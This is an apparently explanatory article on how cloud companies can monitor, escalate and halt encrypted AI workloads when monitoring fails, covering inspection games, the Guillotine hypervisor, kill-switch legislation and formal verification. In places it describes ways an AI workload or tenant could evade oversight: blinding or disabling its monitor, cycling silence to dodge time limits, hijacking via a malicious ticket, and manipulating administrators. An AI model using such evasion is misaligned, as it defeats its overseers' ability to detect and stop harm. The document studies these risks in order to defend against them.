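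With *H* at $5 million and *L* at $50,000, this is the cheapest option when *p* is between about 0.06 and 8.6 per cent. The company should continue without a review if *p* is below that range and halt at once if it is above. The 0.5 per cent in the example is well inside the range.

The review's speed matters as well as its accuracy. If a tenth of the harm happens before the review ends, the upper limit drops from 8.6 to 4.8 per cent. An agent that can wreck a database in seconds will do all its damage before anyone can respond, so the company has to restrict it before the review starts.

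Encrypting a guest probably also makes the reviewer less accurate. A reviewer can read an ordinary guest's memory, but for an encrypted guest the company has only measurements taken from outside it, the tenant's explanation and perhaps an inspector's verdict. The published error rates for power classifiers can't stand in for the reviewer's error rate, because they measure how well a classifier recognises training rather than harm.

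### What if the tenant knows the policy?

The probabilities so far have been fixed, but a tenant that knows how the company responds to missing readings can adapt. Economists study such situations as inspection games. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces these games to work by Dresher and Kuhn in the early 1960s on how the United States and the Soviet Union could monitor arms-control agreements.

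Suppose the tenant would gain *G* = $100,000 by misusing its agent on a night without readings, and would lose *F* = $900,000 if a review exposed the misuse. A review costs the company *c* = $2,000 and, for now, always exposes and stops misuse. The tenant's result comes first in each cell:

| | Company reviews | Company doesn't review |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant behaves | 0, −$2,000 | 0, 0 |
| Tenant misuses agent | −$900,000, −$2,000 | +$100,000, −$5 million |

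If the company never reviewed, misuse would always pay. If it always did, the tenant would behave, and the company would be tempted to save the $2,000. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random, with each side's rate making the other indifferent:

Review rate = *G* / (*G* + *F*) = 10%
Misuse rate = *c* / *H* = 0.04%

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a version in which the offender's profit equals the inspector's loss. An AI agent's victims can lose far more than its owner gains, so the table keeps the two amounts separate.

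Under these formulas, raising the penalty to $1.9 million leaves the misuse rate unchanged, because the company responds to the tenant's greater caution by halving its review rate. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives the same "paradox of penalties" for an AI system and its auditor. It also cites laboratory experiments in which harsher punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts, so penalties may work better than the formulas suggest. In theory, cheaper reviews would also help, cutting the misuse rate to 0.01 per cent if each cost $500.

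A company can do better still by committing to a review rate in advance. If it promises to review a random sample of slightly more than 10 per cent of the nights without readings, and keeps the promise, misuse loses money on average. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) describes an organisation that similarly commits to inspecting a random 10 per cent of the AI-written code that has passed a first check. In the paper's model, the organisation can lower its expected payment by inspecting less often and paying more for the outcomes it does inspect. Larger fines would similarly let the company review fewer nights, but a tenant can't pay more than it has, and a fraudulent one may disappear.

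The reviews also have to be unpredictable. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover and the opponent can count the inspections. Both sides randomise at each stage while inspections remain. A company that budgets for ten reviews a month should therefore not let tenants find out when it has used them up.

Reviews that often fail to find anything are a more serious problem with encrypted guests. If a review exposes misuse with probability *d*, the company has to review

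*G* / [*d*(*G* + *F*)]

of the nights without readings. At *d* = 50 per cent, that is 20 per cent of them. At *d* = 8 per cent it exceeds 100 per cent, so even reviewing every such night would not deter the tenant. A review that succeeds just over 8 per cent of the time is worth its price as a precaution and still useless as a deterrent.

Fixed policies are easy to exploit. If the supervisor always lets unreadable workloads run, a dishonest tenant will encrypt its workload or break the monitor whenever it has something to hide. If the supervisor always halts them, no tenant can have privacy, and anyone who can cut off the monitor's readings can cause an outage. In the example, an outsider who cut off the readings from 200 guests would cost their owners 200 × $50,000, or $10 million, without breaking into any of them.

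The game leaves out a limit of deterrence. A fine may persuade a tenant to secure its agent, but it won't stop an agent that a malicious support ticket has already hijacked, because the honest tenant never decided to misuse anything.

In an agreement between governments, the inspector usually can't halt either side's work, and a finding helps only if it comes in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that each choose whether to pause their AI programme or secretly advance it. Each ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as advancing alone, both pausing, both advancing, and pausing alone, so without an agreement both advance. A government that paused can respond to a finding by restarting its own programme, but this cannot undo a breakout the other has already achieved.

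Write *T* for the value of advancing alone, *C* for a mutual pause and *R* for a race. If monitoring exposes a secret advance in time with probability *m*, and the rival's restart then leads to a race, cheating doesn't pay when

*m* > (*T* − *C*) / (*T* − *R*)

With made-up values of 10, 6 and 2, the chance that monitoring succeeds in time has to be more than one half. A false alarm could also do far more harm than halting a chat service, because the rival might restart its programme in response to a fault in a meter.

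### What rocket operators do when the data stops

Rocket operators face a problem unusually close to the supervisor's. If a rocket goes off course, a safety system can destroy it or shut down its engines. But when the tracking data fails, nobody on the ground knows whether the rocket is still flying normally. *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists harmless causes of lost data, such as expected communication gaps, and dangerous ones, such as a malfunction that also sends the rocket off course.

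Under that guidance, the system starts a countdown when all tracking data disappears and aborts if the data hasn't returned by the end. To set its length, engineers simulate failures that begin at different points in the flight and exclude those in which the rocket would break up by itself before reaching a safety limit. They set the countdown to the shortest time in which the rocket could reach a limit in any of the remaining simulations.

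The countdown also has to be long enough for data to return after an ordinary interruption. The FAA wants 99 per cent confidence that the data would return before the countdown ends. If the two requirements conflict, the operator can refine the analysis, move the safety limits or change the mission.

The right response to lost data also depends on where the rocket was when the data stopped. If it had left its normal path but could still complete a useful mission, the simple option is to wait only as long as the signal should take to return, normally a second or less. If it was too far off course for a useful mission, the abort should be immediate, unless the debris could hit a populated area. Once the rocket can no longer reach a safety limit, for example because it is in orbit, lost data should not trigger an abort.

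US federal launch rules have the same structure. The August 2026 text of eCFR's *§ 450.108 Flight abort* requires operators to abort if tracking data is invalid and further flight could violate a safety limit. It also requires them to design those limits to avoid aborts that would put the public at more risk than continued flight.

A supervisor could set a countdown for a blind workload in the same way:

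time in which 99% of innocent outages end ≤ countdown ≤ shortest time to serious harm

The upper limit on the countdown depends on what the guest can reach. If theft of the weights were the only worry and a rate cap made it take weeks, a countdown of several hours would be reasonable. An agent that can run commands on other companies' servers could do serious harm in seconds, so no countdown would satisfy both limits. The company then has to block the agent's commands as soon as the readings stop, but it can leave the rest of the service running.

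Halting a guest differs from destroying a rocket in two ways. First, a supervisor can resume a paused guest later, so a mistaken halt should usually do less harm. Second, hostile software could exploit the time limit on silence. If the limit were ten minutes, the software could go silent for nine minutes, report for one and repeat, leaving the company without reports 90 per cent of the time. The supervisor therefore also needs a limit on total silence over a day or a week.

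### The case for each default

Some AI services already fail open. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the content filter on its Azure OpenAI service is down or too slow, the customer's request still completes, without filtering. The response carries the usual success code, and an error message in a separate field shows that the filter didn't run. Microsoft advises developers to check for this message. An application that doesn't will treat unfiltered text as filtered, and its users may not know that the filter failed.

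Failing open can be sensible when other protection remains. Analysts at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, concluded that losing the alarm displays in a reactor's control room adds little overall risk. They found no automatic shutdown that had resulted from an operator missing an alarm. But stopping a dangerous system doesn't always reduce the need to monitor it. The analysts also noted that many automatic features are unavailable when a reactor is shut down, so operators have to perform safety functions by hand.

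Operators can also escalate rather than continue as normal or halt. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Mis-steps at Indian Point Nuclear Plant* describes an evening in 1999 when a drained battery disabled about 75 per cent of the control-room alarms at a plant in New York State. The operators declared an emergency at the lowest of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's four levels. They notified state and local agencies within 14 minutes of the battery's failure, and the commission half an hour after that.

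The case for failing open, or letting an AI workload continue when monitoring is lost, is strongest when the gate still limits traffic, harm would take hours or days to develop, and many people depend on the service. That case fails if one event can disable both the monitor and the other protections. For example, if a company runs its telemetry and its gate on the same hardware, a single fault may disable both, so the company can't rely on the gate to limit traffic while telemetry is down.

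Failing closed suits functions that can do irreversible harm quickly, especially if the workload can blind the supervisor. It also costs little before launch. If delaying a start costs an honest tenant $500, the threshold in the worked example falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, so even a small doubt justifies waiting. This supports NVIDIA's policy of refusing to release a model's key when attestation fails. The same argument doesn't show that a guest in the middle of a repair should stop as soon as a certificate expires.

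Failing closed is a poor default for a hospital's diagnostic model, for example, even when the risk is serious. If a sudden halt could injure patients, *L* includes those injuries and may be as large as *H*, in which case the threshold is 50 per cent. The company would do better to remove the model's access to outside networks, which stops most attacks and lets the diagnoses continue.

One default for a whole workload is therefore too crude. A company can let the tenant's chat replies fail open for a while and make the agent's commands to outside servers fail closed, if the tenant agrees beforehand and the company can separate the two kinds of traffic.

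### Matching responses to situations

No published standard appears to cover these decisions for encrypted AI workloads. The table combines the cost rule, the inspection game and practice in other fields, and nobody has tested it as a policy.

| Situation | Response | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Guest is encrypted by agreement, and outside readings fit the declared work | Continue, with occasional random reviews | The guest gains access to tools that could do more harm than the gate can contain |
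| Attestation fails before launch | Don't start the guest, and tell the owner why | A delay would endanger people |
| Many guests lose their readings at once | Continue on a countdown, repair the shared equipment and keep the gate's limits in force | The gate fails too, or one guest caused the failure |
| One guest loses its readings | Start the countdown, block its riskiest functions and review | The silence recurs, or the company's own meter contradicts the tenant's explanation |
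| Silence outlasts the countdown | Pause the guest and escalate | Stopping would be more dangerous than continuing |
| Readings arrive but don't fit the declared work | Ask for an explanation and review | The work could cause serious harm before the review ends |
| Good evidence that the guest disabled its monitor | Cut its network, pause it and escalate | The evidence turns out to fit a fault |
| An attack is under way | Cut the network and pause the guest at the same moment, keeping its memory | Copies are running elsewhere and need stopping at the same time |
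| A halt could endanger people | Remove the dangerous functions, keep the essential ones and escalate | Someone can take over the essential work safely |
| A treaty inspector loses a meter at the operator's site | Record a failed check and demand access by a fixed deadline | The operator refuses, or the failures recur |

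## Who decides after an escalation, and what happens meanwhile?

Suppose the support agent's GPU readings stop at two in the morning. The cloud company starts a countdown and blocks the agent's commands to outside servers. It still needs to know who will decide what happens next, and what the guest may do before that decision is made.

*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) gives one detailed answer, though for a more extreme situation. It proposes a hypervisor for AI models that could threaten humanity. The design is an untested workshop proposal and would need specially designed chips. It also requires the supervisor to be able to inspect everything in the model's memory, which an encrypted guest prevents.

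### How Guillotine works

Guillotine runs the model and the hypervisor on separate processor cores with separate memory. On an ordinary server, a guest and the hypervisor can share cores, and traces left in the caches can reveal information about the hypervisor to the guest. Under Guillotine, the model's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory, so the model is much less likely to find a way to escape.

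The hypervisor has full access to the model. It can pause a model core, read and change its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time, or power it down. It can also keep the model from creating new executable code, to prevent self-improvement.

The model reaches all devices through controlled channels called ports. To use a network card, a disk or even a GPU, it writes a request in shared memory and alerts a hypervisor core, which examines the request and, if it seems reasonable, operates the device itself. A misbehaviour detector checks the hypervisor's records for signs of trouble. Mickens and colleagues only sketch how the detector might work.

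Guillotine has six isolation levels. The last column of the table applies them to a confidential guest, which the proposal doesn't cover.

| Level | What happens under Guillotine | What changes if the guest is encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under normal checks | The checks may cover only destinations, volume and timing |
| Probation | Limits on inputs and outputs, or extra logging | The limits work, but the logs may hold mostly ciphertext |
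| Severed | No ports; the cores stay on so that the hypervisor can examine the model | The guest is cut off, but only an inspector inside it can examine it |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the cables | The guest's memory is lost before anyone outside could read it |
| Decapitation | As offline, but with cables damaged so that someone has to replace them | The same |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the hardware | The same, and any encrypted disks on site are lost too |

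Encryption therefore interferes much less with restricting the workload than with getting the information needed to choose a level of restriction. A detector that follows the model's internal calculations can't work from outside the guest, and one that reads only prompts and replies needs the tenant to make them readable at the gate.

Some other parts of Guillotine's design can be kept in a weaker form. A company can reserve processor cores for one guest, although on current chips those cores still share some caches with others. An inspector at the guest's top privilege level could block unapproved code, as PS-UIE does. But Guillotine also forbids direct links between a model and a device, and some owners of confidential guests want those links for speed.

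### Voting on the isolation level

Seven administrators share control of a Guillotine system. Any three can move it to a stricter level, but relaxing the level takes five. The hypervisor's software can tighten restrictions by itself but can never relax them. Mickens and colleagues chose these numbers to favour safety, even if a model has manipulated some administrators.

One or two corrupt administrators can't change the level by themselves. Three can shut the system down and keep it down, because the other four are too few to restart it. Releasing a dangerous model takes five. If each administrator independently had a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, the probabilities would be

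At least three corrupt: about 0.38%
At least five corrupt: about 0.0006%

A corrupt group would be about 600 times more likely to have enough votes for a wrongful shutdown than for a wrongful release. The real gap is probably smaller, because an argument or bribe that works on one administrator may work on several, and administrators who report to the same manager are hardly independent.

The rule is also the same for every step up, so it lets three people flood a data centre as easily as they can limit a model's network access. It would be safer to let one person impose a restriction that is easy to undo and to require more votes for more damaging steps. For an encrypted guest, the extra votes should start at the offline level, because cutting the power destroys evidence that a pause would keep.

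Votes also take time to collect. If each administrator has an even chance of answering within ten minutes at two in the morning, there is a 77 per cent chance that at least three will answer in that time and a 23 per cent chance that at least five will. The first restrictions therefore have to be automatic, and an honest tenant may have to wait until morning to get them lifted.

### Losing the heartbeat

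The hypervisor cores and the administrators' console also exchange regular signals, called heartbeats. If either side fails to receive one, the system goes offline. This protects against a hypervisor that has crashed or stopped responding to its administrators, but not against a corrupt administrator, because the console keeps sending heartbeats no matter who is using it.

The heartbeats travel on dedicated lines, so an internet outage wouldn't interrupt them, but a loose cable or a crashed console would. Mickens and colleagues don't say how often the signals should come. If one came every second and one in a million went missing, the system would shut down about every

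1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Waiting for three missed heartbeats in a row before shutting down would prevent nearly all shutdowns caused by isolated losses, but not those caused by a cable that stays loose for a minute.

A deliberate outage is harder to deal with. Anyone who can cut the line to the console can force the system offline, which normally takes three votes, and restarting it then requires five administrators to agree. If the guest is encrypted, an intruder could cut the line to destroy evidence of a break-in, because going offline erases the guest's memory.

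If a confidential guest's heartbeat is lost, a cloud company could cut the network and pause the guest, then turn off the power only if the heartbeat doesn't return. The hypervisor has to carry out the pause. If the hypervisor might be compromised, which is the danger Guillotine is designed for, cutting the power is safer, even though it destroys evidence.

### An escalation for a guest nobody can read

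The company could handle the support agent's missing readings as follows. The procedure is only a proposal, and the times are examples.

1. **At once:** The gate blocks the agent's outside commands and any new destinations, and caps the remaining traffic. The tenant can't start more guests or get more GPUs. Chat replies continue, and the company copies its own logs to a place the guest can't reach.
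2. **Within five minutes:** The company sends the guest a fresh random number and asks for a new attestation.
3. **At the same time:** It contacts the tenant by a route that doesn't pass through the guest, such as a telephone number in the contract. It says which readings stopped, what it has restricted, what would end the restrictions and when the deadline is.
4. **After one hour:** If the readings are back and the explanation fits the outside evidence, the company lifts the restrictions in stages. Otherwise it pauses the guest and keeps its memory.
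5. **Within 24 hours:** The company, the tenant and an auditor whom both accepted in advance decide whether to resume the guest, save it for investigation or end it. If they can't agree, it stays paused until a final date set in the contract.

The restrictions come first because they determine how much time everyone else has to respond. Without them, the agent could do damage before anyone answered the phone. Once the gate has blocked the agent's outside commands, an hour may be reasonable. If the company suspects that an accomplice is receiving commands as chat replies, the chat has to stop too, because an hour would be too long to leave it running.

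The length of the deadline also depends on how fast people answer. Suppose the tenant takes 30 minutes on average and is equally likely to answer in any given minute, however long the company has already waited. The chance of an answer within *t* minutes is then

1 − e^(−*t*/30)

That gives 86 per cent after one hour and 98 per cent after two. The second hour adds only 12 percentage points, while a possibly harmful guest keeps running under restrictions. The formula doesn't suit a small firm whose only engineer is asleep, so the contract should require the tenant to have somebody on call.

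If the tenant does not answer an escalation, the default should be to pause the guest, because neither a dishonest tenant nor an outsider would then gain much by causing the silence. If the guest could carry on, a dishonest tenant would ignore the telephone. If the company ended it, an outsider could destroy an honest tenant's work by jamming its telephones for an hour. A pause still wastes computing time (eight GPUs idle for a day lose 192 GPU-hours), so the parties should agree beforehand who pays if the alarm was false. Where a pause could endanger people, the default should instead be to keep the essential functions running under the restrictions.

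### What each person can find out

An escalation improves the decision only if it reaches someone who has different evidence, because seven administrators looking at the same unclear power reading know no more than one does.

| Whom the company asks | What they can learn | What they can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Its own engineer on duty | Whether neighbouring guests failed too; power, traffic and exit codes | What the agent is doing |
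| The tenant | Recent software changes, its own logs and the contents of its disks | Whether an intruder in the guest has falsified the logs |
| The model's provider | Whether it has released or disabled the key, and whether other customers have reported trouble | What this agent has been told or has done |
| The auditor | Which source code matches the attestation, and any log for which it holds a key | Anything that nobody logged |
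| The owner of a server the agent contacted | The commands that arrived there | Why the agent sent them |
| A government agency | Intelligence and reports from other companies | The guest's memory, unless somebody can supply a readable copy |

The fresh attestation adds little information. A valid report can't show why the GPU readings stopped, and if no report arrives, the company has a second failed check that may have the same cause as the first.

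The tenant may know less than the company expects. Under NVIDIA's reference architecture, administrator logins to a running guest should normally fail, so the tenant may have only the logs its software was written to produce. A tenant that is misusing the agent can also lie. The company should therefore ask for something it can compare with its own records, such as the time of an update or the address of a server under repair.

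The owners of the servers that the agent contacted can probably give the best evidence of what it did. The agent's commands are encrypted in transit, but the receiving server has to decrypt them to carry them out. The company knows the servers' addresses from its gate. If it calls three customers whose servers the agent worked on that night, and each finds only ordinary repairs in its records, misuse becomes less likely. If a stranger reported a break-in from the same guest, that would settle the matter much faster.

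### Who has the authority to stop the guest?

The cloud provider can physically stop the guest at any time, but it needs the right to do so. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that cloud providers should help enforce AI rules, much as banks check their customers and block suspicious payments. A provider could act on a regulator's decision or on its own terms of service. It could slow a workload while someone investigates, turn it off, or close the customer's account.

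Heim and colleagues consider closing accounts highly feasible and note that providers already do it widely. They judge that a provider can't yet act against a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. In the support agent's case, the company can suspend everything the tenant runs, but it can't restrict the agent alone unless the agent's traffic takes a separate route.

A general right to suspend accounts also leaves much of the escalation unsettled. The contract for an encrypted guest should specify which lost signals allow the company to restrict the guest, whom the company must call, how long it must wait and whether it must keep the guest's memory. It should also name someone to hear complaints. Heim and colleagues also want an appeal process, along with formal rules on access to computing power and a clear division of authority between government and industry.

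Heim and colleagues' review of US law, from early 2024, found that the government had only narrow power over cloud customers. It could make a provider restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but it had no explicit power to make one stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later. Existing powers also didn't cover risks from models developed in the US. Heim and colleagues offer a conceptual model, not a finished policy. They warn that a provider with close financial ties to an AI developer has a strong incentive to help it hide violations, and such a provider should not make the final decision on whether to halt that developer's work.

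The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*). An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

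This article wouldn't settle the support agent's case even then. The agent may not count as high-risk, and the duty applies to the system's provider and the organisation that uses it. It gives the cloud company hosting the agent no right to stop it. Cutting the power from outside may not meet the standard, because an agent that stops halfway through a repair can leave a server in an unsafe state. The tenant would need a stop procedure inside the guest that finishes or reverses the current step.

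In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would go further. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in a House committee on 26 November. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill would cover only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so it would hardly ever apply to a tenant like the one in the example.

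Several of the bill's provisions resemble the escalation above. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that an order would have to be proportionate, and that officials could first have a company limit access, cut computing power or disable one capability. The company would carry out the order itself, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and confirm what it had done. Grounds for an order include an AI system concealing its actions from monitoring or undermining the monitor. A loss of readings would not justify an order unless somebody could show that the system had caused it, which is difficult when nobody can inspect the guest.

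Encryption would also make such an order harder to carry out. A developer whose model runs in a customer's confidential guest can't delete the model remotely, and would need an expiring licence or the cloud company's help. The records would have to be outside the guest before the order arrived. The definition of an incident also leaves a gap by excluding structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face break-in, disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began in such a test.

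Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, doubts that the government could act quickly enough. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might treat the legal minimum as sufficient. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio, who fears that a switch used too readily, or without clear standards, could disrupt many businesses overnight. Thierer's point about speed seems right for an agent that does its damage in seconds, but it is weaker for a case like the July attack, which lasted days. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, say it is unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. A contract can settle those questions for one guest much sooner than Congress can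 settle them for a whole industry.

### When the parties are states

A treaty inspector who loses a meter has no authority above both governments to escalate to. Suppose two rival states adopted Guillotine's voting rule for every data centre, with each state appointing three of the seven administrators and a neutral body appointing the seventh. Few governments would accept this arrangement, because either state could shut down the other's data centres with its own three votes, but neither could restart its own without at least one vote from its rival. Even with the neutral vote, a state would have only four votes, which is too few for a restart.

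*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what states could do if they no longer trusted the monitoring of AI chips. It starts from an agreement that bans training above a certain amount of computing but lets existing, safe models keep serving users, so monitoring has to distinguish training from serving. The agreement can fail even if nobody cheats, because it may be enough for each side to think the other has probably found a way around the monitors.

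The first fallback is to let the other side see everything that runs on the chips. Services could continue, but confidential computing would lose its purpose, since a rival's inspectors would see the workloads it was meant to hide. Barnett expects states to resist intrusive checks, especially at military sites, but cites the START nuclear treaties as evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections despite deep distrust.

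As a last resort, states could power off or physically disconnect their chips and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. This keeps the workloads secret, because an inspector can check that a machine has no power without reading anything on it. But it stops all the permitted work too. If a data centre with 10,000 GPUs stayed off for 30 days, it would lose

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million GPU-hours

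At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that is about $22 million in computing alone. The harm to hospitals, companies and public services that relied on the models could be much greater, and it would grow as more of them came to depend on AI.

States could limit disruption by applying a fallback only where monitoring has failed. If an inspector lost the readings from one hall, the operator could have a week to restore them before having to choose between opening that hall to inspection and switching it off. The operator would have to stop moving chips out of the hall as soon as the readings failed, because otherwise it could use the week to hide the chips.

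Barnett's ranking of the dangers supports a short deadline. It classes the loss of trust in chip monitoring as reversible, but the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. These are judgements rather than measurements. If they are right, a mistaken power-off wastes weeks of work, whereas failing to catch a dangerous training run could force states to monitor every cluster large enough to run the model, including those with only a few GPUs.

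## How can the monitor itself be verified?

The cloud company starts escalating when its monitor raises an alarm or stops reporting, so a faulty monitor could leave the support agent running unchecked. To trust the monitor, the company needs a different kind of evidence for each of three claims: that the monitor's code does what the designers specified, that its detector recognises prohibited work, and that its stop command stops a guest.

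| Claim | Best evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The code meets its specification | A machine-checked proof | Whether the specification asks for the right thing, and whether the hardware behaves as assumed |
| The detector recognises prohibited work | Trials on known examples, including disguised ones | Disguises that nobody tried |
| The stop command works | Deliberate faults and timed drills | Failures that nobody staged |

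Mickens and colleagues want Guillotine's hypervisor to be formally verified. Researchers have now formally verified several hypervisors and similar programs, but these proofs support only claims about the code.

### What a proof of the code establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification in every state and for every input, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody runs. People write the proof with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step.

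The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps programs isolated from one another. In 2009, its developers finished proving that its C code behaves exactly as specified. For some configurations, their proofs also cover the compiled program and show that one application can't read or change another's data, or take its resources, without authorisation. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since then. But its developers have found small defects in every kind of unverified code around it, such as the code that starts the kernel.

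seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take for granted, including about 340 lines of Arm assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code and correct hardware. For an AI server, the most important assumption concerns direct memory access, which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or don't misbehave, and an AI server is full of GPUs and network cards that work this way. The project also lists multicore operation and Intel's virtualisation features among the unverified configurations in which it has found defects. As Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns, building on a verified kernel doesn't make the whole system verified.

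KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, is much harder to verify because it and the rest of Linux come to more than 2 million lines of code. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) split KVM into a core of 3,800 lines that controls all access to guests and a large remainder that they treated as hostile. They proved that the remainder can't use the core to read or alter a guest's private data. The work, which produced a hypervisor called SeKVM, took two person-years.

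They found most of the bugs only when they tried to prove security, because code can match a specification that is itself insecure. They also describe a flaw that earlier proof methods would have missed. When a hypervisor gives a guest a page of memory, faulty code might briefly give the guest access to the neighbouring page and then correct the mistake. The final state is right, but another processor could have read a different guest's data in the meantime.

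The proof closest to the supervisor's situation is for the firmware that manages Arm's confidential virtual machines. *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that an early prototype of this firmware keeps a guest's data secret and unaltered, even if the hypervisor is hostile. A reader has to trust only about 200 lines of specification. The same team reports in *Enabling Realms with the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (2023) that the work exposed several hidden bugs, which Arm's developers confirmed. The firmware has since changed, and Vafeiadi Bila (2024) describes Arm's further checks of its specification and C code.

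RealmEye puts its inspector in this firmware, and the proof doesn't cover the added code. An inspector that reads a guest's memory and reports on it would violate the confidentiality theorem unless the specification listed its reports as permitted disclosures. Someone would have to write that exception and prove the theorem again.

The Arm proof excludes availability by design. The hypervisor can always stop running a guest or take back its memory, and a guest that tries to use memory it has lost can't continue. The supervisor can therefore stop a guest, but the proof doesn't show that the supervisor's own software will issue the order.

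### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, now runs formally verified code in a commercial hypervisor. In June 2026 it made this code, the Nitro Isolation Engine, generally available on servers with its Graviton5 processors. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes the engine as a separation kernel, a minimal program that keeps compartments apart but does not determine what runs in them. The rest of the Nitro hypervisor creates and schedules guests, but it must call the engine to carry out any operation that touches a guest's data.

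The models and proofs run to about 330,000 lines. According to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, they cover the main commands for managing guests, the guests' power controls and part of the handling of memory and instruction faults. They don't yet cover PCI device management or the virtual interrupt controller. When AWS announced the engine in December 2025, Mulligan (2025) wrote in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that it "behaves as specified for all operations", but the later, narrower description by Chong, Dockins and colleagues is the safer guide to what has been proved.

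Saidi adds in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume a correct compiler and correct hardware. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. Until they do, customers have to trust AWS's account of what it proved.

The engine doesn't yet help much with large AI models. Techzine's *AWS Graviton5 available via M9g and M9gd instances* presents the new machines mainly as hosts for databases, web applications and other general work. A guest normally accesses a GPU as a PCI device, which the proofs don't cover. A treaty inspector would also need evidence that a particular server was running the verified version, which would again depend on attestation.

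### Why a proof of isolation doesn't validate the detector

A proof needs a precise statement to prove. AWS can state mathematically that operations on one guest leave another guest's private data unchanged, but nobody has an equally precise statement of what counts as an AI agent attacking a network.

Even for a simpler target such as hidden training, a proof would cover only part of the detector. It could show that the code in Kimpson's monitor calculates each score correctly and raises an alarm when a score exceeds the threshold. Whether hidden training produces a score that high depends on how a GPU draws current, which someone has to measure. If an operator spoiled the reference recordings, the monitor would miss the training even though the proof was valid.

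Isolation is also compatible with any behaviour inside the guest. The Nitro engine would protect a chat service and a break-in tool equally well.

The proofs cover one part of the stop command, the shutdown of a guest, and AWS proved that the verified operations always finish. But an alarm has to pass through a detector, a decision and the unverified part of the hypervisor before it reaches the engine.

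A gate is easier to verify than a detector because its rules can be exact. For example, engineers could prove that a small enough program never lets a packet out to an address that isn't on the list. AWS has moved in a similar direction with Greenlight, a preview service for AI agents. PCQuest's *AWS re:Invent 2026* describes it as applying mathematical reasoning to an organisation's policies. A company that wants strong guarantees should therefore put as much of its policy as it can into rules about destinations, devices and quantities, rather than leave it to the detector.

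### What a monitor can enforce by watching and stopping

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider asked what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can only stop it. He showed that such a policy has to meet three conditions:

1. Each run can be judged by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing it does later can put that right.
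3. Every violation happens after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such policies safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad event never happen, and the monitor enforces this by stopping the program just before it would happen. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because the monitor also has to observe the step that would break the policy.

| Policy for the support agent | Is it a safety property? | Can the cloud company see the violation? |
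|---|---|---|
| Never contact a server off the list | Yes | Yes, at the gate |
| Never update a model's weights | Yes | Only indirectly, from power readings |
| Never run a command from a list of forbidden ones | Yes | Only if a gateway can read the commands |
| Finish every repair eventually | No; an unfinished repair could always be finished later | Not by any particular moment |
| Reveal nothing about one customer to another | No; it depends on how the output would change if the data changed | Not from a single run |

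A repair deadline would make a violation visible, but stopping the agent wouldn't finish the repair. The last policy resembles the confidentiality property that AWS and the Arm researchers proved. They had to prove it in advance because no monitor could establish it by watching one run.

A gate can do slightly more than Schneider's monitor because it can hold messages back as well as stop the program. For example, it could collect all the commands in a repair and release them only once the sequence was complete and acceptable, though it would still have to read the commands.

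### When permitted and prohibited runs look the same

Encryption creates a limit that a better classifier can't overcome. Let *O*(*r*) be everything the monitor observes during a run *r*, such as power readings, exit codes and the size and timing of messages. A fixed rule *D* takes those observations and returns either "halt" or "continue". Suppose that run *a* is permitted, run *b* is prohibited, and the monitor observes exactly the same in both:

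*O*(*a*) = *O*(*b*)

Then *D* receives the same input both times, so

*D*(*O*(*a*)) = *D*(*O*(*b*))

The rule therefore halts both runs at the same moment or halts neither, because it can't treat them differently until the observations differ.

Randomizing the rule doesn't help. If it halts with probability *h* on these observations, it wrongly halts the permitted run with probability *h* and fails to halt the prohibited one with probability 1 − *h*, so the two error rates always add up to 100 per cent.

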